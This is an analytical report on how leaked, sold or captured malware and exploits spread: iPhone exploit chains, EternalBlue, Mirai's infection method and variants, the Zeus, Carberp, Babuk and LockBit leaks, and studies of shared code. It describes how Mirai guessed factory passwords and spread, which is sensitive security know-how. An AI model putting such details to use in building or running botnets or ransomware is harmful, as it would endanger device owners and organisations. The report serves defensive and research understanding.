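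Nobody has publicly shown that Williams sold Coruna. The Department of Justice has not identified the exploits he sold, as Lawfare points out, and Trenchant also had people working on exploits for Google Chrome. The timing is suggestive, because the Russian espionage group had Coruna by the summer of 2025, after Williams had spent years selling to a Russian broker. But he admitted to selling eight components and Coruna contained 23 exploits, so he could have supplied only part of it unless some components contained several exploits. Coruna's earliest known user was a surveillance company's customer, and no public evidence connects that customer to the broker.

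### DarkSword before and after its publication

DarkSword, a more recent chain of iPhone exploits, spread faster than Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its use from early November 2025, when an unidentified group used a fake Snapchat website to attack people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it appeared in Turkey in an operation linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. By December UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword. In January 2026 another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia.

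The chain used six flaws and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Three were zero-days when attackers exploited them. But every infection also depended on two kernel flaws that, according to Google, Apple had patched before attackers used them, so a fully updated phone was probably safe from the full chain. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025.

Each user had apparently received the same basic code and adapted it. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone. The group in Saudi Arabia was less careful, and for a time its software sent the same exploit to every phone instead of choosing one for the phone's version of iOS. A Russian comment in UNC6353's copy suggests that the group left one setting in because it did not know whether later stages needed it.

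A good explanation for this pattern is that several customers bought from one developer or its resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought DarkSword's developers had probably also written the data-stealing program that UNC6353 installed. It expected that other surveillance companies or attackers also had DarkSword.

In March 2026, somebody put a version of DarkSword on GitHub. Its developers had written it entirely in JavaScript, which browsers receive as text, so even a copy captured from an attack would have been fairly close to source code. UNC6353's data-stealing program still had many of its code comments. This helps explain why iVerify co-founder Matthias Frielingsdorf thought the GitHub files were so easy to repurpose. Whoever uploaded them may have captured them rather than bought them.

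It is harder to establish who used DarkSword after it was uploaded to GitHub. All the campaigns that Google described had begun by January. UNC6353 was still attacking Ukrainians in March, but it had its own copy. An attack after the upload could come from an existing customer, a new one or somebody who had downloaded the files, and no public count seems to separate them. The upload mainly gave access to people who lacked the money or contacts to buy such a tool, and by then Apple had patched all six flaws.

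### Capture, resale and publication compared

| Tool | Probable route | Known users | Warning to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemstour and DoublePulsar | Capture | One group, perhaps two | Symantec described the attacks three years after the first known use |
| Jian | Capture or theft | One group | Lockheed Martin caught it; patch about 29 months after the earliest date in the code |
| Coruna | Resale | Three in about ten months | Flaws already patched; public report 13 months after Google first saw it |
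| DarkSword | Sale to several customers, then publication | At least four before the upload | Google told Apple within about two months of first seeing it |
| EternalBlue | Publication | At least three groups in four weeks, many more later | NSA warned Microsoft; patch a month before publication |

Exploits spread fastest through publication. Within days of the April 2017 release, DoublePulsar was on tens of thousands of computers. Coruna took a few months to move from each known user to the next, and DarkSword reached its first three known users in about a month. The speed of capture is hard to measure because nobody knows when the copying took place. EpMe existed by 2013 and APT31 had apparently rebuilt it by October 2014, but the group may have had the files for most of that time or only for a few weeks.

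How many people used a tool depended largely on what they needed to get it. Capturing a tool takes access to the right network and the skill to rebuild it from what arrives. Buying one takes money and contacts, which rules out most criminals but evidently not all. Anyone with an internet connection can get a published tool. Even so, a few users can cause a lot of damage, as the criminals with Coruna did when they attacked everyone who visited their sites.

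Publication gave defenders the most warning, because they could read the same files as the attackers, but they could still miss an exploit. The April 2017 release included another NSA exploit, EpMo. The file had been on GitHub for four years, yet Itkin and Cohen believed nobody had publicly discussed it before 2021. When a tool spreads by resale, everyone involved has a reason to keep it secret, so defenders usually have to catch somebody using it to learn that it has spread.

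Capture gives the least warning, since the agency that made the tool may not know that somebody has copied it. The NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue after the Shadow Brokers had announced themselves, but Buckeye and APT31 made no such announcement. The known cases are those in which somebody eventually discovered the copying, so there could be many others. An agency can't know which of its exploits a target has recorded, but it knows how often it has used each one. This is a reason to report a flaw to the software's maker after a certain number of uses, even without any sign of a leak, although the agency would lose whatever intelligence the exploit was still producing.

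## How Mirai worked and how others changed its code

Mirai was much simpler than the exploits that spread among governments, which were valuable because few people could have written them. It got into devices by using their factory passwords. Its author gave away all of the source code, so others could run or improve the program without rebuilding anything from captured traffic or finding a seller.

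### How Mirai took over a device

Each bot searched for machines that accepted logins through remote-control services such as Telnet, an old system for typing commands to a computer from elsewhere. It sent connection requests to random internet addresses, skipping those on a built-in list. It didn't wait for one address to answer before trying the next, so even a cheap camera could try many.

When a device answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from its list of 62. If one worked, the bot sent the device's address and login details to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the device's processor type and installed the matching version of Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed this cycle from the released source code.

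The new bot deleted its own program file and ran under a random name, which made it harder to find. It shut down other malware on the device, including other people's versions of Mirai, and closed the login services a rival could have used. It then scanned for more devices while it waited for attack orders.

Ten guesses from a list of 62 may seem too few. If a device uses one of the listed pairs, and each guess is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that a single visit succeeds is

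$$1-\left(\frac{61}{62}\right)^{10}\approx 0.15$$

But bots came back. After five visits the chance is 56%, and after 14 it is 90%.

### Counting the bots

Researchers could recognise Mirai's scanner by its connection requests. Every connection request contains a number that is normally random, but Mirai always set it to the address it was contacting. Antonakakis and colleagues looked for such requests in traffic reaching a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses that researchers monitor for scanning. They expected about 86 matches by coincidence over seven months but recorded 116.2 billion.

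That works out to one Mirai request per address roughly every 12 minutes. If each request led to a new set of password guesses, a device whose password was on Mirai's list had a better than even chance of being infected within about an hour of going online.

The requests came from 55.4 million addresses, but that figure overstates the number of bots because internet providers often give home connections new addresses. The researchers instead counted how many machines were scanning at the start of each hour.

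The botnet appeared on 1 August 2016. In its first minute, 834 devices were scanning. It had 11,000 devices after ten minutes and about 65,000 after 20 hours. Early on, it doubled about every 76 minutes. At that rate it would have grown from 11,000 to 65,000 in just over three hours, so its growth must have slowed well before the end of the first day.

Mirai spread slowly compared with earlier worms. Blaster, which attacked Windows computers, had doubled its infections every nine minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that the devices Mirai infected were too weak to scan faster, that it tried too few passwords each time it contacted a device, or that the loader could not keep up.

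In September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, 41.5% of them in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Before Mirai, Colombia had only 1.7% of the world's Telnet devices, but it had 14% of the infections, possibly because the vulnerable brands sold well there.

These machines were weak, and most of them scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. The attack on Brian Krebs's website reached 623 gigabits per second, but with 200,000 to 300,000 bots, each needed to send only 2 or 3 megabits per second. There is strong evidence that Mirai was responsible. Of 12,847 attacking addresses that Akamai logged, 96.4% belonged to machines the telescope had recorded scanning with Mirai's quirk.

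Elie Bursztein, a Google researcher who co-wrote the 2017 study, writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that Akamai had to stop protecting Krebs's site.

### Why the author gave it away

Anna-senpai presented the release of 30 September 2016 as a retirement from the DDoS business, prompted partly by the security industry's attention, and wrote, "I made my money." Anna-senpai also claimed that Mirai had usually controlled up to 380,000 bots through Telnet alone, but that internet providers' clean-up after the Krebs attack had cut this to about 300,000.

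The figure of 380,000 is higher than anything the telescope recorded for that period. Anna-senpai may have exaggerated or may have counted devices that were never all online at once. But if the botnet was shrinking, Anna-senpai was giving away code already losing its value, which makes the stated reason more believable.

The author may also have released the code as cover, as KrebsOnSecurity suspected, because the attention that made the business less attractive also made arrest more likely. Krebs still publicly identified a suspect in January 2017, and the man later pleaded guilty.

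The released code included two months of further work. Antonakakis and colleagues examined 24 versions that people had uploaded between 7 August and the release on 30 September to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. In that time Mirai's author added passwords and began to identify command servers by domain name, so that bots could still find a server if its address changed. A sample from 29 September removed rival malware more aggressively.

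### Who was running the copies

After the release, researchers could no longer assume that a Mirai attack came from the original group. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 Mirai samples from VirusTotal and from decoy devices that they and Akamai had put online. The released code had 46 different passwords, while the 48 password lists in the samples contained 371 between them.

To work out who was behind the samples, the researchers looked up the command servers' names and addresses in historical records of which domain names had pointed to which addresses. Two domains that had used the same address probably belonged to the same operation, and each new address could lead to more domains. The researchers repeated the search until they had the 33 separate groups of servers, or clusters. The smallest was a single server, and the largest had 112 domains and 92 addresses.

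A bot has to look up its command server's name before it can connect, so the researchers used lookups at a large US internet provider to estimate the size of each cluster. They also compared the clusters with the attack orders that Akamai's fake bot had received, which connected the samples to particular victims and sometimes suggested a motive.

The method can miscount operators. An operator who kept two sets of servers entirely separate would appear as two clusters, and unrelated criminals who rented from the same host might appear as one. Bursztein thought there were fewer operators than clusters because three clusters had attacked the same Minecraft servers, but rivals could also have chosen the same popular target.

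A court admission later supported one attribution. The researchers had concluded that the cluster attacking Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, was unconnected with the original botnet. The cluster's operator then admitted in court that a competing Liberian provider had paid him $10,000 for the attacks. Bursztein wrote that this validated the clustering. The admission confirms an important case, but one success among 33 clusters can't show how often the method was wrong.

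The 64,000 orders the fake bot received included many repeats. After Antonakakis and colleagues merged identical orders sent within 90 seconds of each other, 15,194 attacks remained, or nearly 100 a day. The attacks were aimed at 5,046 targets, about half of them in the United States. Many of the targets were game servers, and the variety of the rest suggests that some operators were selling attacks to anyone who would pay.

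Akamai's data can't show how much the release increased the number of attacks. Its fake bot started running only three days before the source code came out, so there is almost no earlier data to compare the later figures with.

### The largest botnet ran unchanged code

The operators who changed Mirai most were not the most successful. The table shows three of the largest clusters and one that changed its code quickly:

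| Cluster | Most lookups in one day | Known victims | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Dyn, gaming services | None visible in the samples |
| 1 | 58,335 | Krebs, the hosting company OVH | The original botnet |
| 2 | 36,378 | Lonestar Cell | A router exploit, automatically generated server names, a shorter list of addresses to avoid |
| 23 | Ranked 19th of 33 by lookups | – | Several rounds of new passwords |

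Cluster 6 attacked Dyn on 21 October 2016, three weeks after the release. Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into internet addresses, so the attack cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Most of the early attack commands were for bursts of about 25 seconds, and later ones were for one hour and five hours.

Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the operator was probably after gaming services and disrupted those websites by accident. The Dyn addresses in the orders were all linked to Sony's PlayStation service, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox Live and other gaming servers that day. Only 71% of the attacking addresses matched known Mirai scanners, so other machines may have taken part.

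One of the most disruptive attacks of 2016 therefore took very little programming. The attackers had to set up servers and keep a large botnet running, but they could use the released code as it was.

Cluster 23 shows that new passwords did not guarantee growth. They would have helped only if many devices used them and no other botnet had already infected those devices. Cluster 6 may have had better timing or a faster loader. Bad luck could also explain cluster 23's result.

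The ranking is uncertain because it relies on lookups from one US provider, while most bots were in South America and Asia. A cluster could have been much larger than its American traffic suggested. But Antonakakis and colleagues' general point probably holds, because only a very large error would put cluster 23 near the top.

### Competition and the peak of 600,000

Mirai's new operators had to compete with each other and with older malware for the same devices, because publishing the code did not increase the number with factory passwords. The network company Level 3 told KrebsOnSecurity that a botnet program called Bashlight had infected nearly a million devices and was targeting many of the same ones as Mirai.

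Competing operators sometimes attacked their rivals' command servers. Of the 484 command servers that gave orders to Akamai's fake bot, 47 were targets of a Mirai attack. A successful attack could stop a rival's server from giving orders while the attacker's own bots looked for devices to take over.

Apart from one short peak, the total number of Mirai bots never rose above the 200,000 to 300,000 of September 2016. The release of the source code gave many more people a botnet, but it also divided this population among them, which may have made the largest attacks harder to carry out. Bursztein noted that very few variants grew big enough to take down major websites.

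The number of bots briefly peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, about two months after the release. On 26 November a variant began to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers remotely. This gave it access to devices that password guessing had not reached. Several European providers suddenly appeared among the most infected networks but had dropped back by 10 December, probably because they patched their routers quickly.

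The variant was also buggy and knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline while trying to infect them. Its operator, who was also behind the Lonestar attacks, later said he had wanted to control the routers quietly and had never meant to stop them working.

The timing suggests that the new exploit, rather than the release alone, caused the peak. If the release had been enough, the number of bots should have risen in October, when the copies began to spread. The release still mattered because it gave the operator a finished botnet program, so he only had to write or find the exploit.

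By the end of February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000. A few providers accounted for much of the fall, which suggests they had acted against the infections. Telefónica Colombia alone went from about 39,000 bots to fewer than 1,000.

### What later developers kept

People went on changing Mirai long after the original botnet had gone. In *Tracking Mirai variants*, Liu and Wang (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples collected between August 2016 and May 2018 and identified over 1,000 command servers. Each version compiled for a different kind of processor counts as a separate sample, so the number of samples is not the number of developers.

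Liu and Wang therefore compared how the samples attacked. The released source has ten attack methods, each with a number that the operator sends to start it. Developers added, removed and renumbered methods, so the same number could make one operator's bots launch a different kind of attack from another's. The researchers found 126 combinations of numbers and methods and treated each as a variant.

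Many of the changes were small. The original set of attack numbers was the most common, appearing in 4,488 samples. The second most common set, found in 3,890 samples, had one extra number.

Almost everybody also copied one of the author's mistakes. Mirai disguises its settings, including the command server's address, with a four-byte key, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. But Mirai applies all four bytes in turn to each character, which always has the same effect as applying one particular byte. Researchers can easily try all 256 possible bytes.

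Every sample that Liu and Wang collected used this scheme, except those of the variant Satori. Developers had changed passwords, servers and attack methods for almost two years without fixing a weakness that exposed them to investigators. Perhaps they didn't notice it, or it never caused them enough trouble to matter. Of the roughly 10,700 samples that Liu and Wang list by key, 44% still had the author's original key and another 37% shared a single replacement.

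The researchers also used the keys to link variants with different names. Samples called Cult, OWARI and JOSHO had the same key, similar settings and the same command server, so the same people probably ran all three. A shared key on its own is weaker evidence, because somebody could have copied the code without changing the key.

One group of OWARI samples, for example, is hard to interpret because the samples reported to 12 different command servers but fetched software from the same download server. Liu and Wang suggested that either one group ran everything or the developer had hidden the download instruction in code that he passed on to other people. In the second case, the people who used his variant would have been building a botnet for him as well as for themselves.

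Other developers made larger changes. Satori, which Liu and Wang count as a branch of Mirai, had its own way of disguising its settings, and one version mined cryptocurrency. Famera and colleagues, whose 2025 study covered Moobot, also treat Satori and a program called Mukashi as Mirai variants.

Hajime, which appeared within weeks of Mirai's release and also attacked household devices, is harder to classify. Liu and Wang wrote that Hajime and another botnet, Reaper, had only borrowed "ideas or code" from Mirai, which leaves open whether their developers copied any of the program. Hajime's bots passed instructions to each other, while Mirai's all received theirs from a central server. This difference makes it more likely that Hajime's developers imitated Mirai's method than that they edited its source code.

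People could have copied Mirai's method of guessing passwords without its source code, so only programs that contain Mirai's code clearly benefited from its release. Counting every botnet that guesses passwords as a descendant of Mirai would exaggerate the release's effect.

Developers have also taken individual parts of the code. Liu and Wang report that other malware families, including a cryptocurrency miner, borrowed Mirai's scanner, while Evooo1Bot's developers kept the attack component. Both parts had been tested on hundreds of thousands of devices, so developers had little reason to write their own.

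### Mirai traffic in 2026

Mirai's attack code seems to be in wide use ten years after its release. In its report for July to September, the internet security company Cloudflare (2026) names Evooo1Bot and Dysphoria as new variants in the market for household botnets. Cloudflare classified 57.23 petabytes of the attack traffic it blocked in August as Mirai's. One of the attacks lasted more than two days.

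Cloudflare gives Mirai's share of the quarter's blocked traffic as 46.5%, in the same sentence as the August figure of 57.23 petabytes. But 57.23 petabytes is only 21% of the quarter's total of 272.6 petabytes. The higher percentage may cover all three months, in which case Mirai accounted for nearly half of the traffic. Even 21% would be remarkable for code that anybody has been able to study since 2016. The report doesn't explain how Cloudflare recognises Mirai, so the category may include unrelated programs whose attacks look similar.

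### Why the largest attacks grew fiftyfold

Cloudflare (2025) dates the record attack of 31.4 terabits per second, which it blocked, to early November 2025. This attack is easy to confuse with the attacks on Cloudflare and its customers that began on 19 December. The largest of those reached 24 terabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*.

| Date | Peak, in terabits per second |
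|---|---|
| September 2016, Krebs | 0.62 |
| September 2016, OVH | About 1, according to the company |
| Late 2024 | 5.6 |
| May 2025 | 7.3 |
| October 2025 | 29.7 |
| November 2025 | 31.4 |

The Hacker News (2026) attributes the November attack to Aisuru and Kimwolf, which Cloudflare treats as a single botnet. Cloudflare describes the infected devices in its report on the attack but doesn't say whose code they ran, so the record can't simply be credited to Mirai.

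Mirai's code can't explain why the record for the largest DDoS attack rose so quickly in 2025, even if Aisuru's developers started from that code. The record took about eight years to grow from 1 to 5.6 terabits per second, then grew by the same factor again in about one more year. Mirai's source was available to anyone throughout, so something else must have changed in 2025.

Cloudflare estimates that Aisuru-Kimwolf consisted of 1 to 4 million infected machines. That is three to 20 times the 200,000 to 300,000 that Mirai had when it attacked Krebs. If all of Aisuru-Kimwolf's machines took part, each contributed 8 to 31 megabits per second, roughly three to 15 times as much as a Mirai bot in 2016.

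These ranges are wide, and OVH's figures give a somewhat different answer. OVH said 145,000 devices produced its attack, or about 7 megabits per second each. On those figures, a botnet of 4 million devices would explain nearly all of the growth without any increase in what each device sent. But Bursztein's group could not check OVH's numbers because OVH did not take part in the study.

The devices and their connections had probably improved too. Aisuru-Kimwolf consisted mainly of Android televisions, which generally have faster processors than the cameras and video recorders of 2016. Home connections can also carry more outgoing traffic than they once could. In Spain, the fastest country in Cloudflare's speed tests for 2025, the average upload speed was 206 megabits per second, several times what each bot would need even by the highest estimate. Many of the infected televisions were presumably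 on slower connections.

A better program could account for some of the difference, since it might find more devices or make each one send more data. No public measurement separates this effect from the growth in devices and bandwidth. But it would have been very hard for any program to produce 31.4 terabits per second from the devices that Mirai controlled in 2016, because each would have had to send more than 100 megabits per second.

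The record attacks are also a poor guide to what most victims face. The November attack lasted only 35 seconds, and Cloudflare blocked it automatically. In the third quarter of 2026, attacks above 1 terabit per second fell to 251, from 805 in the previous quarter, and 98% of the network attacks that Cloudflare blocked stayed below 1 gigabit per second. Cloudflare considers even 1 gigabit per second more than enough to overwhelm a server or website. If each bot sent as much traffic as in the Krebs attack, 300 to 500 of Mirai's original bots would have been enough to reach that level, so somebody who copied the code and captured a tiny share of the vulnerable devices could have done serious damage.

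## Which other malware leaks were reused and which were not

EternalBlue and Mirai are famous because of what other people did with them, so they can't show how often leaked code is reused. Nobody seems to have listed every known leak and checked what happened to each one. Suppose people reused 100 of 1,000 leaks, or 10%. If all 100 became well known, along with 90 of the other 900, someone who studied only well-known leaks would calculate a reuse rate of 53% (100 of 190).

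Predictions made at the time of a leak don't show whether the code was later reused. When the source code of a program for attacking Russian financial institutions leaked, Kaspersky's *Recently leaked malware source code isn’t Carbanak* predicted "a huge ripple effect", but somebody would have to check later whether that happened.

A fairer test includes leaks that seem to have had little effect. People reused two of these, Carberp, a program for robbing bank accounts, and Vault 7, a large collection of CIA files, but much less visibly than they reused Mirai.

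### Zeus and Carberp

Zeus was a banking trojan, malware that steals money from victims' online bank accounts. By 23 March 2011 its source code was on sale on at least two criminal forums, and in early May somebody posted it for free. The Danish security company CSIS compiled the code and found that it worked "like a charm", according to The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011).

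Ice IX, the first known descendant of Zeus, appeared before the Zeus source code was released for free. RSA FraudAction Research Labs' *New Trojan Ice IX Written Over Zeus’ Ruins* (2011) reports that a programmer showed it to Russian-speaking criminals in late April and openly said that he had based it on Zeus. He had presumably bought the source code or got it from somebody who had. If RSA's dates are right, the public release can only have helped with later versions, although Securelist's *Ice IX, the first crimeware based on the leaked ZeuS sources* treats Ice IX as a product of the leak.

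By August, Ice IX was on sale for $1,800. That month, the security company Trusteer found that somebody had apparently added parts of Zeus to a worm called Ramnit. eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* reported the finding and noted that Ramnit made up 17.3% of the malicious software Symantec had detected in July. The change to Ramnit, which followed the free release of Zeus by about three and a half months, is a better measure of the release's effect. The sellers of Citadel, another Zeus descendant, told customers that they had "simply perfected the good old Zeus", according to Webroot, and charged for extra services.

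Carberp's source code leaked in much the same way. On 5 June 2013 a forum member offered it to a single buyer, with bids starting at about $25,000, and by the end of the month anybody could download it. Krebs on Security (2013) wrote that a team of at least two dozen hackers had developed Carberp and used it to steal an estimated $250 million from banks. CSIS confirmed that this code, too, was complete and working, according to BetaNews' *Source code for Carberp security threat leaks into the wild* (2013).

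Carberp has fewer known descendants than Zeus, but MITRE's *Carberp* (2020) says that its leaked source became the foundation of Carbanak, a backdoor criminals used for financial gain. When Carbanak's source later became available, Google Cloud listed a component in it that bypasses a Windows permission check and also appears in Carberp. That component alone wouldn't prove that Carbanak descends from Carberp, because Carbanak's developers borrowed widely and copied code wholesale from Mimikatz.

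The CIA reused Carberp too. In its 2014 user guide for Stolen Goods 2, a tool that kept malware on a computer through restarts, the agency wrote that the leak had let it "easily steal components as needed". iTnews' *CIA used Carberp code to build persistent malware* says the documents don't mention whether the CIA ever used the tool on a target. Outsiders know about this reuse only because somebody later leaked the CIA's files. Other intelligence agencies could have reused Carberp in secret, so the short list of its known descendants may be incomplete.

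### Vault 7 and Hacking Team

WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7 on 7 March 2017. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of leaking it. The first batch contained 7,818 web pages and 943 attachments, but these were mostly documentation, and WikiLeaks initially held back the hacking tools' source code.

Documents can still help an attacker. Cisco's researchers studied the files and found that the CIA could exploit a flaw in 318 of the company's switch models. Cisco had no patch for it at first. Other people could have learned from the same pages. But someone who writes a new program based on an idea in a document leaves no copied code to find, so this kind of reuse is very hard to show.

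In November 2017 WikiLeaks published the source of one CIA program, Hive, which passed information and orders between the agency's malware and its operators. The first known variant appeared almost five years later. Turing and Wang, in *警惕:魔改后的CIA攻击套件Hive进入黑灰产领域*, report that a honeypot run by the Chinese company Qihoo 360 caught it on 21 October 2022. They identified it by comparing its code with the leaked source. No antivirus program on VirusTotal recognised the file at the time. The Hacker News' *CIA's Hive Malware* (2023) quotes them saying this was the first time they had caught a Hive variant in use, so they may have missed earlier ones.

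One reason for the delay may be that Hive doesn't break into devices itself. The people behind the 2022 variant had to exploit a vulnerability in F5 network equipment to install it. Criminals could also already get source code for other remote-control programs, such as Gh0st RAT, so Hive gave them little they lacked.

Working exploits can be much more attractive to criminals. In July 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. The files included an exploit for a flaw in Adobe Flash that Adobe had not yet patched, and criminals were using it within days.

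### Babuk, Conti and LockBit

According to Cisco Talos, an alleged member of the ransomware group Babuk published the group's source code in September 2021. Talos also calls the leak "seemingly an operational error" in another article, so the reason for it is unclear. The code included a version for ESXi, VMware software that runs many virtual computers on one physical server. An attacker who encrypts the files on such a server can disable all of those computers at once.

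Ten families of ESXi ransomware contain Babuk's code, according to SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware*. The researchers looked for programs with an ungrammatical status message from Babuk's source, "Doesn't encrypted files". They then compiled Babuk and compared the candidates with it. This is fairly strong evidence, since two developers are unlikely to independently make the same mistake in English and also write nearly identical functions.

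SentinelLABS saw little reuse of the Babuk code through early 2022. That year Trend Micro found Cheerscrypt, which used an altered version against ESXi servers, and the ten families emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Researchers mostly watch Windows, so they may have missed earlier cases. Delamotte, who worked on the SentinelLABS analysis, told SC Media that ESXiArgs, a large campaign, had probably shown more criminals how valuable these servers were. The campaign took place in February 2023, so it can explain only the later part of the increase.

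Even with Babuk's source code available, researchers disagree about which programs descend from it. Cisco Talos counts ESXiArgs as a Babuk variant. SentinelLABS found that the two programs had entirely different main functions and shared little except an open-source encryption method, which anyone could have used. This makes Talos's classification look wrong.

SentinelLABS's count may also be slightly too high. One of the ten families resembles ransomware from the group REvil, but REvil was already attacking ESXi servers in June 2021, three months before the Babuk leak. SentinelLABS suggests that Babuk, REvil and a third group, Conti, might have hired the same developer, in which case some of the shared code would not have come from the leak.

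Conti was large and well organised, with middle managers and a human resources department, but its leaked chats from early 2021 show that it was struggling to make its ESXi ransomware work. A version appeared in April 2022, and SentinelLABS thinks that Conti may have got it working with Babuk's code. Somebody published Conti's own source code in early 2022, after the group had declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within weeks, a group called NB65 was using a modified version against Russian organisations.

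According to Trend Micro, a developer associated with the LockBit group leaked its builder in September 2022. A builder is a program that produces finished ransomware from settings the user picks in menus, so using one takes even less skill than using source code. A previously unknown group calling itself the National Hazard Agency was using the LockBit builder shortly after the leak.

Kaspersky analysed 396 LockBit samples and traced 312 of them, or 79%, to the leaked builder. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* reports that many had the builder's default settings. The 79% may include samples made by LockBit's own members, who could have used the same builder. The 77 samples, or 19%, whose ransom notes didn't mention LockBit are a better indication of the share made by outsiders. That share could be well above 19%, because some outsiders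 may have kept LockBit's name to frighten victims. SC Media names Bl00dy, Buhti and GetLucky among the other groups using the ransomware.

People were still using the leaked LockBit builder in 2024. Kaspersky's *LeakedLockBitbuilder-based ransomware impersonates employees and self-spreads incident analysis* (2024) describes an attack in Guinea-Bissau in which criminals who had already stolen an administrator's credentials used the builder to make self-spreading ransomware.

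Many of the people who reuse leaked ransomware seem to be beginners. Cisco Talos found that several such groups demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while established gangs typically demanded millions. Talos suggests that the low demands came from individuals testing their software or newcomers to the business. But its comparison covers only some of the people who reused leaked code. Ransom House, which took code from Babuk, had been extorting companies since 2021.

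### Measurements of shared code

Studies that collect malware source code in bulk depend less on famous cases. In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) gathered 516 programs from forums, code-sharing sites and old hacker magazines. They discarded 11.6% because the code was fake or they couldn't test it, leaving 456 programs from 428 families, dating from 1975 to 2016.

To find matching passages in C and C++ programs, the researchers used Deckard, which compares the structure of code and can recognise a copy even after someone has renamed everything in it. They also compared the text of files directly, which misses altered copies but produces fewer false matches. They then grouped nearly identical matches and checked them by hand.

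Deckard, a tool that detects copied code, reported 7,655 matches among 115 C and C++ programs, but 87% were false. The 984 real matches averaged 112 lines. Direct comparison found 973 real matches, with an error rate of 6%.

Calleja and colleagues classified 200 of the matches by purpose:

| What the shared code did | Matches |
|---|---|
| Malicious work, such as breaking in or spreading | 96 |
| Routine work, such as handling files and network messages | 64 |
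| Held data, such as lists of passwords | 23 |
| Hid the program from antivirus software and analysts | 17 |

Programs that shared code were usually dated one to four years apart. Developers therefore seem to prefer recent code, but the same person may have written both programs.

Shared code doesn't always mean that one program descends from another. Carberp and a later program, Rovnix, share about 3,000 lines, but the same lines also appear in a trojan from 2004. They describe parts of Windows, and all three developers may have taken them from somewhere else. Some malware also shares code with Git, a legitimate tool for programmers, because both contain standard data for common calculations.

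A newer and much larger study, *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), collected 6,032 Windows malware projects from GitHub, dated from 2000 to early 2025. It looked for shared functions in the C and C++ projects and used the projects' dates to work out who had copied whom.

Li and colleagues found that developers spent more than two decades reusing code from viruses and worms written around 2000, and that copies inherit bugs. Half of the 20 projects that reused the most code from Mydoom, a 2004 worm, contained the same two programming errors, compared with 6% of all the C and C++ projects. Mirai's descendants also inherited its weak disguise.

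The long lines of descent are less certain than the inherited bugs. Li and colleagues also used Deckard and acknowledge that its false matches can interfere with their results. The 87% error rate in the earlier study may not apply to theirs, but it is reason for caution. False matches could also help explain why they found reuse over decades when Calleja and colleagues mostly found it within four years.

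The MASCOT dataset also leaves out the easiest kind of reuse, in which somebody changes only the settings or the description. Li and colleagues removed these copies because they would have dominated the analysis, but many people made only such changes when they reused Mirai and the LockBit builder.

Neither study measures how often people reuse a leaked program. The researchers could collect only code that was already public, and they didn't count the attacks each program led to. They do show that copying between malware families is common, which makes the reuse of EternalBlue and Mirai less surprising.

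### What seems to make reuse likely

The table leaves out Hacking Team and Conti, for which it is harder to give a count.

| Leak | First known reuse | Known descendants or users |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus, May 2011 | Before the free release; about 3.5 months after it for Ramnit | At least three programs |
| Carberp, June 2013 | By 2014 | Carbanak and a CIA tool |
| Hive, November 2017 | Almost five years | One variant |
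| Babuk, September 2021 | Within months, but rare for about a year | About ten ESXi families, and others |
| LockBit builder, September 2022 | Shortly after the leak | At least four groups |

Any explanation of why some leaks were reused and others weren't is an inference, because the cases are few and differ in several ways at once. Whether the code worked as released doesn't explain much of the variation, since Zeus and Carberp both worked, though it probably matters a great deal to beginners, who can't repair broken code. Calleja and colleagues could also run nearly nine tenths of the malware source they collected, so most of the source in circulation may be usable.

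The number of remaining targets seems more important. Hacking Team's exploit became much less useful once people installed Adobe's patch. Zeus, Babuk and LockBit don't depend on one flaw, so no single patch makes them useless. Criminals could still use LockBit's builder two years after the leak.

Leaked code also seems more likely to be reused if criminals can make money from it. Ransomware and banking trojans can bring in income almost directly, whereas Hive was built for spying. But ransomware is also much easier to notice, because it leaves a note and its victims ask for help. This could explain some of the difference in reported reuse between LockBit and Hive.

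The skill needed to use a leak probably affects who reuses it more than whether anyone does. People used LockBit's builder with barely any changes to its settings. Carbanak's developers and the CIA reused Carberp, and they had the skill to pick out the parts they wanted. Babuk fits this pattern less well, because its code was useful to people who couldn't write Linux malware, but few of them seem to have used it in the first year.

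EternalBlue and Mirai were unusual because they could also break into other people's machines. Someone with a copy of Zeus, Babuk or LockBit still had to find a way in, for example by stealing a password or tricking an employee. This is probably why none of these other leaks led to an outbreak as sudden as WannaCry, though people reused some of them for years.

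## What takedowns, arrests and patches achieved

Once code has leaked, defenders can try to remove the copies, prosecute its authors, seize the servers that control infected machines, or fix the machines it can attack. The results have varied widely, and only some were measured.

### Removing copies from GitHub

GitHub lets people publish malware and exploits for research, but its rules forbid using the site to deliver malware or directly support an attack. The rules also let GitHub restrict a file that attackers are using in a current campaign. GitHub revised the rules in June 2021, after removing a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's email server software in March, while criminals were breaking into those servers. Many researchers objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub.

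These rules allow people to post Mirai's source code for others to study. Famera and colleagues cited a public copy on GitHub in their 2025 paper, years after Mirai's creators were convicted. Copies of the Shadow Brokers' files also stayed on GitHub for years.

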